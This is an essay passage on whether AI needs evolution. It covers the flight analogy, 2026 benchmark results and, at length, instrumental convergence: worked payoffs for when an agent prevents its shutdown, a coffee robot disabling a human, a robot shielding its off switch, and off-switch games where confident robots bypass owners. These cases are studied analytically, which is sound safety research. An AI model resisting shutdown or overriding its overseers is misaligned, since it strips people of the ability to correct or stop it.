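The computer scientists Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes made the comparison with AI in *On Computational Wings* (1998). They argued that trying to imitate people had misdirected AI research, much as trying to imitate birds had misdirected early work on flight. Aerodynamics applies to both natural and artificial wings, and they hoped for an account of thinking that would apply to both natural and artificial thinkers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, noting that aeronautical engineers don't define their goal as building machines that could fool pigeons.

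The idea that the same laws apply to nature and machines is older than either of these. The anatomist James Bell Pettigrew wrote in *Animal Locomotion* (preface dated 1873) that a flying machine was possible. The analogy can be stated as an argument with three premises.

- F1. Nature shows that the function is physically possible.
- F2. The function depends on general principles, which apply to anything with the right properties, whatever its origin.
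- F3. People can build things with those properties out of other parts.
- Conclusion: the function does not require evolution.

All three premises are true of flight. F1 is also true of intelligence, since people exist. Jaeger and colleagues reject F2 for intelligence because they think the principles behind it apply only to things that keep themselves alive. F3 can't be true of intelligence unless F2 is.

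Flight by itself therefore shows only that C2 doesn't follow from C1, the claim about how intelligence arose in nature. The same reasoning would take us from "evolution produced every natural flier" to "only evolution can produce a flier", which is false. C2 could still be true, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion.

Newcomb also warned against inferring that nothing is impossible because people have achieved many wonders. One of his examples was an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to bring down rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Nature makes rain, and the physics is general, but the explosions couldn't supply the moist air that rain needs. Nuclear fusion is a more recent example. It powers the stars, and physicists understand its principles well, but decades of work have not produced a commercial fusion power station. In both cases F1 and F2 are true, and the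 difficulty is with F3.

### Why evolved designs look hard to copy

People who doubt that human-level AI is near often mention features of the brain that engineers can't reproduce. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo gives five reasons to expect the brain to look complicated whether or not a simpler design could do the same work. He concludes that such lists of features are almost no evidence for their view.

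- Evolved things are usually hard to understand. Before the Wrights, people couldn't explain how buzzards soar without flapping, and a full theory of flapping flight is still missing.
- A brain ten times larger would use about ten times the energy and would be very hard to get through the birth canal. Natural selection therefore favors intricate ways of getting more out of a small brain. A data center has no such limits.
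- A longer childhood gives an animal more time to learn but also more time to get eaten, so instincts often pay better than learning.
- Natural selection is already trying out variations on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever refinements come at little extra cost.
- A capable brain with no instincts might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct it towards reproduction and may do little to make it capable.

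Kokotajlo argues that human brains would still look as they do even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough to match a human. A complicated brain is about equally likely whether AI is easy or hard to build, so seeing one is little evidence either way.

The fifth reason also bears on the motive claim. If the parts of the brain that make people want things are largely separate from the parts that make them capable, engineers could build the capability without the wants, as Pinker and LeCun suppose.

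Kokotajlo also guessed that the ratio of power to weight in engines had determined when people would fly, and he had an assistant collect figures for engines from the period. The ratio had improved, and the first flights came at about the time that engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He infers that insight and experiment determined who would fly first, but not in which decade. He acknowledges that the data are incomplete and that many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, and he calls the case weak evidence about AI.

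Langley's failure shows that power for weight, the most measurable ingredient of flight, wasn't sufficient. His engine gave about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights' weighed nearly as much and gave about 12. This still fits Kokotajlo's view that many people were close by 1903, but the Wrights succeeded because they also had good wings, efficient propellers and a way to steer. Computing power could similarly be insufficient for AI.

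To answer his argument, a doubter has to name something that brains have and machines lack, then show that powerful AI needs it and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo tries this with the ability to learn from few examples. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A machine that learns slowly might manage call-center work, for which there are plenty of examples, but not running a company or leading an army, where mistakes do serious damage and the world changes before the machine has had much practice. Kokotajlo thinks this could be made into a good argument, though it didn't convince him. He suspects that in 1895 someone could have said equally plausible things about energy efficiency and steering.

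The same test applies to survival pressure. Defenders of the argument from evolution need to show that a machine can't do the dangerous things without having faced that pressure.

### Where intelligence may differ from flight

There is no theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics. Engineers can predict the lift on a wing before building the aircraft, but nobody can calculate from a network's design whether the network could run a laboratory.

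The Wrights didn't have a full theory either. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were still working out how to calculate lift from the circulation of air around a wing, and Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of wings of finite length only in 1918. The Wrights relied on measurements. AI developers do too, and the closest thing they have to a lift equation comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

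loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants the researchers estimated. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. As in the lift equation, no term represents ancestry or survival.

But loss isn't the same thing as intelligence. The Wrights knew what they wanted from a wing and could measure it with a balance, while researchers don't agree on what would count as measuring intelligence. So nobody has established F2 for intelligence as a whole. The best anyone can do is test abilities one at a time to see whether machines can have them without having struggled to survive.

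Fix's point about self-maintenance has more force here. The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flies over 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand without stopping, using stored fat. Afterwards it finds its own food, replaces its feathers and later raises chicks. An airliner makes such a journey in less than a day with hundreds of people on board, but it needs fuel, mechanics and factories, and it cannot reproduce. More than a century of aviation has given us only one thing that birds do, in a form that depends entirely on people.

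That supports Fix's view that a self-sustaining machine would be very hard to build. It doesn't support C2, which is about intelligence.

Flight may also be easier to achieve than intelligence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, while only one living species does science. Kokotajlo's analogy may therefore make intelligence look easier to achieve than it is. But a trait can be rare in nature either because it is difficult to produce or because its benefits seldom outweigh its disadvantages, and large brains use a lot of energy.

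In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue that human-level AI is far away. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, which uses large networks with many layers, to the engine that finally made airplanes possible. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as airplanes did. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and no improvement to airplanes will get anyone there. He says it will take something like a rocket, which works on different principles, and that we don't even know how strong the gravity is that the rocket must overcome.

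Brooks admits that he held his belief before he found the analogy. The analogy illustrates the belief but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that human-level intelligence needs different principles from today's AI. A reader who commented on his essay pointed out that there are many useful kinds of machine between today's AI and a human mind, whereas there is little between the Earth and the Moon. Some of those machines could be dangerous.

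In any case, Brooks's analogy counts against C2, because people reached the Moon by building rockets, without breeding anything. He gives us a reason to expect a long wait for an invention.

### Jets, eagles and cattle

In the Popular Science extract, Pinker points out that jets fly faster and higher than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and carry off cattle. Eagles hunt because they are hungry. Their hunger and their wings evolved together, but lift doesn't depend on hunger, so engineers could build a better flier without hunger. Pinker thinks that intelligence and the wish to dominate also evolved together, and that engineers could build an intelligent system without that wish.

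Used like this, the analogy supports the motive claim by undermining the capability claim, because it only works if a machine that never evolved can outdo an animal that did. Anyone who defends both claims has to explain why flight is a good guide to motives but a bad guide to abilities. Pinker doesn't face this problem, since his doubts about powerful AI rest on other grounds.

The example of flight shows that a machine can have an ability without the appetites that accompany it in nature. It shows less about machines that make plans. A jet doesn't work out how to reach a goal, so it can't find that taking something would help. Planning, unlike flight, may lead a machine to find this even if it has no appetites, and the example of the jet doesn't settle whether it does.

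### What AI systems could do by late 2026

In the 2018 extract, Pinker called each existing AI system an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems it wasn't set up for. That was a reasonable description at the time, when a slight change in a game's scoring rules was enough to defeat a game-playing program.

Mathematics is one area where it no longer fits. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 in the meantime, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the difference.

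These problems do come with a clear question, so Jaeger and colleagues could say that people had already decided what mattered. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of their view because it consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI system scored 0.5% when the Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, the Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information stays available to the model.

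The gap between those two scores shows how much performance depends on the tools people build around a model. A defender could add that a puzzle is still a small, closed world, with far fewer things to notice than a street or a forest. Even so, working out the aim without being told is a modest version of what machines supposedly couldn't do, and within six months the best score had risen from almost nothing to more than half.

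Software work gives a third kind of evidence. The research organization METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts it at at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR warns that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours. Failing half the time would also be unacceptable in most jobs.

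AI still has weaknesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results. This is roughly what we would expect if machines were better at carrying out work than at judging what is worth doing. But there were only two cases, and inexperienced human researchers have the same problem. None of these tests involves a body, either. Pinker wrote in 2018 that driving a car is easier to engineer than unloading a dishwasher or changing a diaper, and high scores in mathematics don't refute that.

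A defender of the capability claim can respond to the successes in two ways. They could say that training is itself a kind of survival pressure, because developers keep what works and discard the rest. This would protect C2 but make C3 false, since AI systems would then face the pressure that the argument says they lack. Alternatively, they could deny that the systems have *real* intelligence, however well they perform. This protects C2 and C3 but weakens C4, because if a system can solve research problems and write software for hours without real intelligence, its lack of it gives little reassurance about what the system might do.

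### The computation that evolution used

Someone could still argue that machines will need a search as long as the one that produced us. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of that search in a 2020 draft report on forecasting powerful AI. She supposed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny worms, each with a nervous system doing about 10^4 operations per second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, or about a billion years in round figures, this comes to:

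10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, one of the largest published estimates for a single AI system. Evolution's total is about 200 trillion times larger. A training run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would still fall short by a factor of about 200 billion.

If developers had to repeat evolution's whole search, they would have no realistic chance of succeeding soon. But the results in mathematics and software came from systems that used far less computation, so those particular abilities don't require a search on that scale.

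We can't infer from the ratio how close these systems are to general intelligence. Most of the 10^41 operations went into worms finding food and avoiding danger, and natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, so the total is a poor measure of how much computation a deliberate search would need. Cotra also counted only what happened inside nervous systems, but a developer who wanted to repeat the process on a computer would have to simulate the physical world in which the animals lived or died. Language models learn from human writing, which evolved minds produced, and aircraft had no comparable advantage.

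Cotra also estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood. This is closer to Kokotajlo's milestone, since he thinks that matching one brain over one lifetime might be roughly enough. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation. Human-level AI evidently didn't arrive as soon as training runs passed 10^24 operations, so either the methods still lacked something or that threshold was too low. Kokotajlo had allowed a few years for working out the details.

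## Would a machine with no survival instinct have reasons to avoid being switched off?

The motive claim depends on M3, the premise that only natural selection or deliberate design can make a system behave as though it wanted to survive. The main theoretical reply is instrumental convergence. An agent with a task has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task once it is switched off. Omohundro's critic, whose objection Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy recorded, asked what machinery would give an artificial system a drive to survive. If instrumental convergence is right, the system needs only the machinery it already uses to plan its task.

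### From the chess robot to the coffee robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would, "without special precautions", resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) sets out the reasoning. The robot's goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. It can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so a robot that compares possible futures will rank that one very low and try to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, but that adults in his audiences have stood up and screamed at him about it.

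Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea in general form. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, the agent can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. It then has an instrumental reason to survive, even if its designers placed no value on its survival. Bostrom claims that this holds under a fairly wide range of conditions, not that it always holds. He adds that software can copy itself, so an agent might accept losing one computer as long as something with the same goals carries on. Such an agent could care more about keeping its goals unchanged than about preserving its hardware.

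Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People feel no such urge to file tax returns but do so to avoid trouble, and a machine could likewise protect itself for practical reasons, without an urge to survive.

Stuart Russell's version is the shortest: a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

### When preventing shutdown pays

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and failing is worth 0. With probability p, somebody will switch the agent off before it finishes. The agent can prevent this, but the time, effort or damage to the task would reduce its payoff by c.

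value of leaving the switch alone = 1 − p

value of preventing shutdown = 1 − c

The agent does better by preventing shutdown whenever p is greater than c. If the chance of shutdown is 10% and preventing it reduces the payoff by 0.02, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90 and preventing shutdown is worth 0.98. If prevention reduces the payoff by 0.20, it is worth only 0.80, and the agent should leave the switch alone. Neither expression includes any value for survival itself. Once the agent has finished the task, it gains nothing by staying on.

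The calculation applies only to an agent that knows about the switch, can do something about it, and chooses between plans by their expected results. An ordinary chess program meets at most the last of these conditions. It chooses among moves on a board, and none of them affects the power supply, so it won't resist being switched off, however well it plays. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because its plans can include actions in the room as well as moves on the board.

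Designers can also add a penalty d for interfering with the switch, so that the agent interferes only when p is greater than c + d. Since p can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough. But it is hard to ensure that the penalty covers every form of interference, such as talking the operator out of pressing the switch, and that the finished system actually has this penalty.

### How many goals favour staying on?

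The example above involves a single goal, but Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to make the thesis precise. It names LeCun, Zador and Pinker among those who think the worry may come from treating machines as human, and tries to show that the worry has a mathematical source instead.

In a toy case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose one of three others. We don't know what the agent's designers reward, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is optimal three times in four, because three of the four outcomes require it. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

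Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Staying on is optimal in 18 of these and shutdown in six. Turner and colleagues count reassignments in this way when they write that "most" reward functions favour something. Their general theorem is weaker than the toy result, since it guarantees only that the larger set of options is better in at least as many reassignments as it is worse.

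The video game Pac-Man illustrates the result. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to these situations therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's real scoring system.

The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions.

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process. It has a limited number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action.
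- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a mistake.
- Only the average reward over an unlimited future counts.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and it could otherwise settle in other states.
- Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of an unlimited future. A one-time loss, however large, makes no difference to an average taken over endless time. In the earlier example, this makes c effectively zero, so the agent has no reason to accept even a small risk of shutdown. For a robot with only an afternoon's work to do, c can matter, so the robot may have reason to accept some risk.

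The assumption that all rewards count equally is the easiest to question, because designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful behaviour. They also warn that real systems rarely learn optimal policies, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that decisions be optimal. It covers a wide range of procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a setting, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. Making mistakes therefore isn't enough for real systems to avoid the problem.

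Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, not as whatever an agent has reason to do. They measure it by how well the agent could do on average across many possible rewards. One of their examples shows that the most powerful position isn't always worth seeking. One route keeps three final states open, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives more power, but the agent should take it only if the state that the second route can't reach is the best of the three, which happens one time in three.

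### The exchange of 2019

LeCun and Zador argued about this with Russell on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun posted a link to the Scientific American essay he and Zador had written. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the conversation.

Russell described a small decision problem in which an agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so if there is any chance of shutdown, however small, the best solution is to press it. Russell stressed that nobody had given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct, and he called his point "a simple mathematical observation".

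Zador's best point was that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, either from them or from robots built to protect them, and Russell's problem left out that risk. He argued that a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter could keep itself running in many harmless ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch, so killing humans would seldom be a good solution. Russell replied that he had only said what was optimal in the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

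Zador was right that Russell's example gives little evidence of how likely violence is. But by suggesting a force field, he conceded a point that contradicts M3, because a robot that shields its own off switch behaves as though it wanted to survive. He and Russell disagreed about how the robot would protect itself.

LeCun relied mainly on safeguards written into the machine's objective. He thought only very stupid engineers would leave them out, as he also said in the post that Yampolskiy quotes, and that competent ones would have a way to add new terms when problems appeared. He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He said that people need laws and education to restrain them, whereas engineers can change a machine's objective directly. If these measures failed, he argued, a second machine designed only to stop the first would beat it, given similar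 computing power.

The penalty in the worked example shows that LeCun's proposal can succeed in principle, but it is harder to get right than brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Even a single caveat about shutdown can be hard to add. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

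Part of the difficulty appears if designers reward the agent for being shut down instead of penalising it for interfering. Suppose finishing its task earns a reward of 1, and it would finish 80% of the time if nobody stopped it. If shutdown also earns 1, the agent does better by getting somebody to switch it off, and if shutdown earns nothing, it has a reason to prevent shutdown. A reward of exactly 0.8 removes both incentives, but the designers have to know the right figure, and the agent still has no reason to keep the switch working.

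LeCun also claimed that instrumental sub-goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones do, and he cited the supposed lack of dominance among orangutans. Orangutans are a poor example, because males often wound each other. In any case, an agent that compares expected results weighs a sub-goal by how much it contributes to the final goal. If being shut down would prevent the agent from achieving any of its task, it will give avoiding shutdown as much weight as the task itself.

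Russell's best reply used an example from LeCun, who had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, since capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a mistake and correcting it. He suggested that they really disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective people couldn't change.

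Bostrom argues that an agent with a fixed objective will usually achieve less of it if somebody changes the objective, which gives the agent a reason to resist the change. Facebook's old ranking system did not plan around the people who might rewrite it. If a machine did, its designers would have to secure their ability to update it, which LeCun appeals to.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the main question was whether people could handle the gap between the values they intend and the objectives they specify. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk. Bengio added that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and people have less time to correct them. This seems to me the most important point in the exchange, because the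 Facebook story is reassuring only if people can survive the first serious mistake.

LeCun made another fair point in 2019, when he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Systems trained to meet an objective carried out what they had learned and didn't look for new ways to achieve it. This defence is weaker now that developers run agents on software tasks lasting many hours, although carrying out long tasks doesn't prove that an agent has one fixed objective.

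Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, later criticised both sides for failing to recognise the question they should have been debating, which was how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective. An imagined robot can show that this probability is above zero, but not how high it is.

Defenders of the motive claim still make LeCun's case. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that instrumental convergence relies too heavily on an analogy between AI and evolved organisms, and that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. The second point is good, but the first fails because the reasoning about coffee and chess would be the same if no organism had ever existed.

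### Useful things that aren't worth pursuing

Philosophers have since made more careful objections. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He gives the example of a superintelligent machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The machine would be irrational to stop and gather resources or improve its own mind, because that would delay the milk.

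Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would make an agent's goals easier to achieve from his claim that agents will probably pursue those things. The worked example fits this distinction, since an agent with a reason to want shutdown prevented still leaves the switch alone when prevention would take too much effort. Building a fortress around its switch would seldom be worthwhile for Gallow's milk robot, but stepping out of reach might be.

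Gallow also disputes how likely a machine is to favour its own survival. He imagines a rational machine whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would choose. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, and says we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the machine will make the choice that promotes its survival.

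This differs from the toy case, where staying on was the better choice three times in four, largely because the toy case has only one shutdown outcome. Gallow's machine can have desires about any feature of the world, including what happens after it is switched off. If shutdown in the toy case also led to three possible outcomes, with rewards drawn in the same way, staying on would be better only half the time. Staying on has an advantage when it provides more options, which it does only in some situations.

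I think Gallow's result seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal would make a machine protect itself. It weakens the case against M3 much less, because nobody will sell a machine with randomly chosen desires. Companies want machines that deliver parcels, write software or run laboratories, and switching a machine off usually interrupts such work. These ordinary goals can therefore give a machine a reason to stay on, whatever is true of most possible goals.

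Goal preservation is also in dispute. Gallow supports Bostrom on this point, but Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, LeCun's plan to update a machine's objectives faces one fewer obstacle. More basically, Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the worked example, promoting a goal means raising the probability of finishing the task, but that definition may not suit goals that an agent can't simply finish or fail to finish.

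### How far the theory reaches

Even an agent that wants power may not want it badly enough to cause a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't support the claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek power tend to take it away from others. In the Pac-Man example, the agent keeps its options open by avoiding a ghost, which takes nothing away from anyone else.

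Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries. A state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about people elsewhere. An AI might similarly want some power but care enough about people to leave them alone. This is a reason to hope for a peaceful outcome, but only if the AI does care about people, and instrumental reasoning doesn't make it care.

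*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the original thesis. Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems depend on particular kinds of reward and environment, so he uses decision trees, which can represent any finite sequence of choices and chance events. His agent can rank the final outcomes in any way but must maximise expected utility. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that knowing this often won't help us predict what an agent will do.

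But many options can't be ranked by power. Whether a boat or a lorry gives a robot more power depends on whether it works at sea or on land, so we can't predict its choice from the general usefulness of power. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could do almost anything would be well placed to pursue almost any goal, so we can more reliably predict that it would choose power.

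Because of Tarsney's exception, the theory is most informative about the very powerful systems that worry Bostrom and least informative about weak ones. Tarsney aims to defend only one premise of the larger argument, and he doesn't conclude that catastrophe is likely. He says it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to remove unwanted tendencies from AI agents.

All of this assumes an agent that pursues goals. Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned that assumption in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that "goal-directed" covers several different things. Businesses will pay for systems that get useful things done, but those systems need not maximise some quantity across the whole world. A system might behave sensibly in each situation without having a consistent ranking of possible futures. The philosopher Maarten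 Boudry goes further and doubts that AI systems have goals at all.

I find Grace's objection the most serious of these, because it concerns whether the theory applies to real machines. A system that picks its next step from habit may never work out how a shutdown would affect its plans. But a machine could reason its way to protecting itself if it plans far enough ahead to notice that a shutdown at three o'clock will prevent it from finishing at four, even if it isn't trying to maximise anything across the universe. Such planning is useful, so developers have a commercial reason to build systems that do it, and Tarsney expects them to choose increasingly agentic ones.

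### A robot that prefers to leave the switch alone

LeCun's side gets some unexpected support from "The Off-Switch Game", a paper Russell co-wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a robot could have a reason of its own to let a person switch it off. Unlike the coffee robot, their robot aims to do what is best for its owner by her own standards, and it isn't sure what those standards are.

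Suppose a robot is considering whether to clear out its owner's garage. It believes there is a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −8 because she wants to keep what is there. The robot can clear the garage at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the owner can let it go ahead or switch it off. For now, suppose that she always makes the right choice.

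clear the garage at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

switch itself off: 0

propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 3.2, the expected harm that the owner would prevent. The robot leaves the switch working because the owner knows something it doesn't, and her pressing the switch would be evidence that the plan was bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the general incentive to wait as:

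incentive = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the owner, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, and E is the robot's expectation. If she always chooses correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

Real owners make mistakes. Suppose this owner is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the plan is good or bad. The robot will still wait for her decision if her error rate is low enough, but how low it must be depends heavily on how confident the robot is about the plan.

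| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Gain from waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 | about 35% |
| 90% | 0.8 | about 8% |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 0.8% |
| 100% | 0 | any above zero |

A robot that is certain it knows best will bypass its off switch if it thinks its owner might press it wrongly. Sometimes we would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

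Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of its owner's wishes to suggest anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. In a later version of the game, from *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about them, and that uncertainty may not be enough.

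In the original game, the owner's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources, such as her diary, might disable its switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself. A more basic limit is that the robot already has the goal of serving her, and the game doesn't cover how to give a machine that goal. If the robot cared only about coffee, her wish to stop it would contain no information about how to get more coffee, and being unsure of her preferences would give it no reason to wait.

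It does refute the strongest reading of Russell's slogan, on which any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown. The coffee robot refutes M3, since it can protect itself although neither evolution nor its designers gave it a wish to live. Whether a machine protects itself depends on what it is trying to do, how it plans and what its designers have done about the switch. Defenders of the motive claim can still argue that the systems companies build will be more like the robot in the garage, but they need evidence about how developers train those systems and how the systems behave when somebody tries to shut them down.

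## Are AI systems free of selection pressure?

The motive claim assumes that people design AI systems and that natural selection does not shape them (M2), and the capability claim assumes that AI systems face no pressure to survive (C3). Both premises are correct in that no AI model has to find food or escape a predator before it can leave descendants. But developers design a model's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing a score and running a training process that finds settings that do well on it. Companies and customers then keep some models and drop others. Some research groups also breed AI programs over many generations.

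### Gradient descent and natural selection

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers, or settings. Developers tune them by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the settings in the direction that reduces the network's error. In each round the network processes some examples, and a program measures how wrong its answers are. For every setting, the program then works out how fast the error would change if that setting were slightly higher. This rate is the slope. Finally, the program moves each setting a little way downhill:

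new setting = old setting − step size × slope

Suppose a toy network has a single setting, w, and outputs w × x for an input x. The correct output for x = 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a higher w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Further rounds bring w close to 3.

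Natural selection could also arrive at 3, but it would need a population of organisms with different values of w. Those with values closer to 3 would leave more offspring, so the average would move towards 3 over the generations. Gradient descent needs only one network, because the slope shows which way to change w without trying alternatives. That network doesn't reproduce or die. Ordinary gradient descent therefore fails the first of Lewontin's conditions, variation within a population, and defenders of M2 are right that it isn't natural selection.

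In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler also argues that selection in machine learning doesn't require self-preservation. An animal must survive to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before every other ability. Machine learning selects among settings, network layouts and training procedures, which don't have to keep themselves in existence because people supply the electricity and replace broken chips. Protecting its own hardware would give a network no advantage during ordinary training, which is a good reason not to expect it to develop anything like hunger or the fear of falling.

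But M2 also says that people have no reason to design a drive to survive into AI, and this matters less if people don't design an AI's behaviour directly. Anyone can see what w does in the toy case, but when a network has billions of settings, its developers know what score they asked for and often don't know how the network achieves it.

### How rewarding finished work could favour avoiding interruption

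Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because it makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. For example, a model might try the same programming task many times while a program scores each attempt. Training then raises the probability of the steps in the better attempts and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones.

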